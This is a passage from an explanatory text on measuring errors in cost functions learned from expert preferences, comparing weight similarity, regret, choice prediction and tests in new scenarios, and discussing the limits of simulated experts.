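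Suppose that for one expert, plan A beats plan B by 3 points on speed and equals it on safety and comfort. For another expert, A is better by 2 points on two of these objectives and worse by 1 point on the third. The total difference is 3 for both experts, and the standard deviation is also the same. Each of the four answers is therefore as likely from one expert as from the other, even though A dominates B only for the first. If the two experts' objectives are related in this way for every plan, no comparison can distinguish the experts.

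This matters less if the planner only needs a total. The walker's choices can show that avoiding a crossing is worth 110 metres to her, but not how much of that comes from danger and how much from waiting. If she later wants a route that puts safety first, the program would need to ask about safety separately. Drago and colleagues prove that a planner that maximizes the learned total always finds the right plan. With two objectives, any plan that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. The guarantees weaken with three objectives and are of little use with more than three.

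With a limited number of answers, the theory guarantees only that the predicted answers are close to the expert's. The bound on the error halves when the number of answers quadruples. "Incomparable" answers make the model harder to fit. The program may stop at a solution that is not the best one, which can leave an error that more answers do not remove.

### Four ways to measure the error

If researchers know the true weights, they can compare them directly with the learned ones. Wilde and colleagues calculate the weight error as

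weight error = (1 − cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights) / 2

The difference between two sets of weights can be measured from the cosine of the angle between them, on a scale from 0 if the weights have the same ratios to 1 if they point in opposite directions. However, this measure depends on the units. If we measure length in hundreds of metres, walkers with w = 20 and w = 95 have the weights (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.95), and the cosine is 0.85. In metres, the same walkers have the weights (1, 20) and (1, 95), and the cosine is 0.999. Researchers should therefore rescale the features before they compare weights, and report how they did it.

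Even with sensible units, the weight error can be misleading about the plan. The pairs below, which use units of hundreds of metres, show both kinds of mistake.

| Values of w | Cosine | Best routes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 95 | 0.85 | [603, 5] for both |
| 95 and 105 | 0.999 | [603, 5] and [703, 4] |

The second mistake is less serious than it looks, because if the true w is 105, the cost of [603, 5] is only 5 metres more than that of [703, 4]. When the cost is a weighted sum of metres and crossings, the loss is at most the error in w multiplied by the difference in crossings between the chosen route and the best one. A small error in w can therefore cause a large loss only when the routes differ by many crossings.

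Regret measures this loss directly. It is zero for the first pair on this trip, but it may not be zero on the next. Suppose the true w is 95, the program has learned w = 20, and the walker must choose between [700, 6] and [850, 3]. The program picks the first plan, which has a true cost of 1,270, while the second has a true cost of 1,135. A cost function meant for repeated use therefore needs to be tested in new scenarios.

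Wilde and colleagues tested whether regret or the error in the estimated weights better predicts performance in new scenarios. In simulated driving, they generated 40 sets of true weights and 200 estimates of each, then made five new scenarios by changing the other car's starting position. Regret in the new scenarios had a correlation of 0.92 with regret in the original scenario and 0.28 with the weight error. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In the task with 18 marked areas, neither measure predicted regret in new scenarios.

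*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learned the wrong weights for a driver but still selected the right routes. The simulated drivers in Shanghai weighed fuel, comfort and time. One driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the program learned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447 from the driver's routes. The learned weights selected the same routes from every starting point, apart from ties, because roads that save time there also tend to save fuel. The error showed up only when the program compared random pairs of routes and got 5 percent of them wrong. If the driver bought an electric car, the roads that save time might no longer save fuel, and the learned weights could select the wrong routes.

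Predicting choices is the only one of these tests that needs nothing but more answers from the expert. But the percentage predicted correctly is hard to interpret on its own. If an expert picks the better plan 88 percent of the time, her true cost function would predict only 88 percent of her choices. And random coefficients can score well if most of the pairs are easy, as may have happened in the spring experiment by Krupa and colleagues. A prediction score also covers only the kind of plans in the test, so Tien and colleagues could get 97.6 percent even though their robot put the spoon behind the patient's head. In some of their experiments, better predictions went with worse behaviour.

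| Test | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of weights | The true weights | Whether the error changes the plan |
| Prediction of unseen choices | Extra answers | Errors in plans unlike those in the test |
| Regret on one trip | The true cost function | Errors that matter only on other trips |
| Regret in new scenarios | The true cost function and typical scenarios | Errors in situations that nobody included |

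Nobody knows a real expert's true cost function, so researchers can't calculate a plan's regret. They can ask her to compare the plan optimized with the learned function to her own plan, and to one based on hand-set weights, without telling her which is which. If they do this for several new missions, they learn whether the learned function produces better plans, though not how much better.

### Simulated experts

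Many trials use simulated experts, partly because regret is easy to calculate when a formula gives the answers. Researchers can also run thousands of sessions, repeat them with different methods and control exactly how many answers are wrong. Such trials are good at exposing weaknesses, because a method that fails with an expert who never tires and follows a known formula is unlikely to work with a person. This is why the failures that Tien and colleagues found are convincing.

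Success with a simulated expert is weaker evidence, because the simulation usually shares the program's assumptions. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, for example, the program was guaranteed to have every feature it needed. Speziali and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic utility functions may not capture real preferences, and plan to test their route planner with real users. A simulated walker also doesn't misread maps, get bored or change its preferences about crossings partway through unless it is programmed to.

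Researchers can make the simulations harder by building in these faults. Merker and colleagues simulate people who ignore certain features when they give demonstrations, and Wilde and colleagues simulate users whose error rate differs from the one the program assumes. Tien and colleagues found that noisy answers and hidden features can both make a learned reward worse. Researchers could also switch between two cost functions during a trial to imitate two experts, or let the weights drift during the session. But a simulation can include only the faults its designers thought of, and the size of each fault is a guess until someone measures it in real experts.
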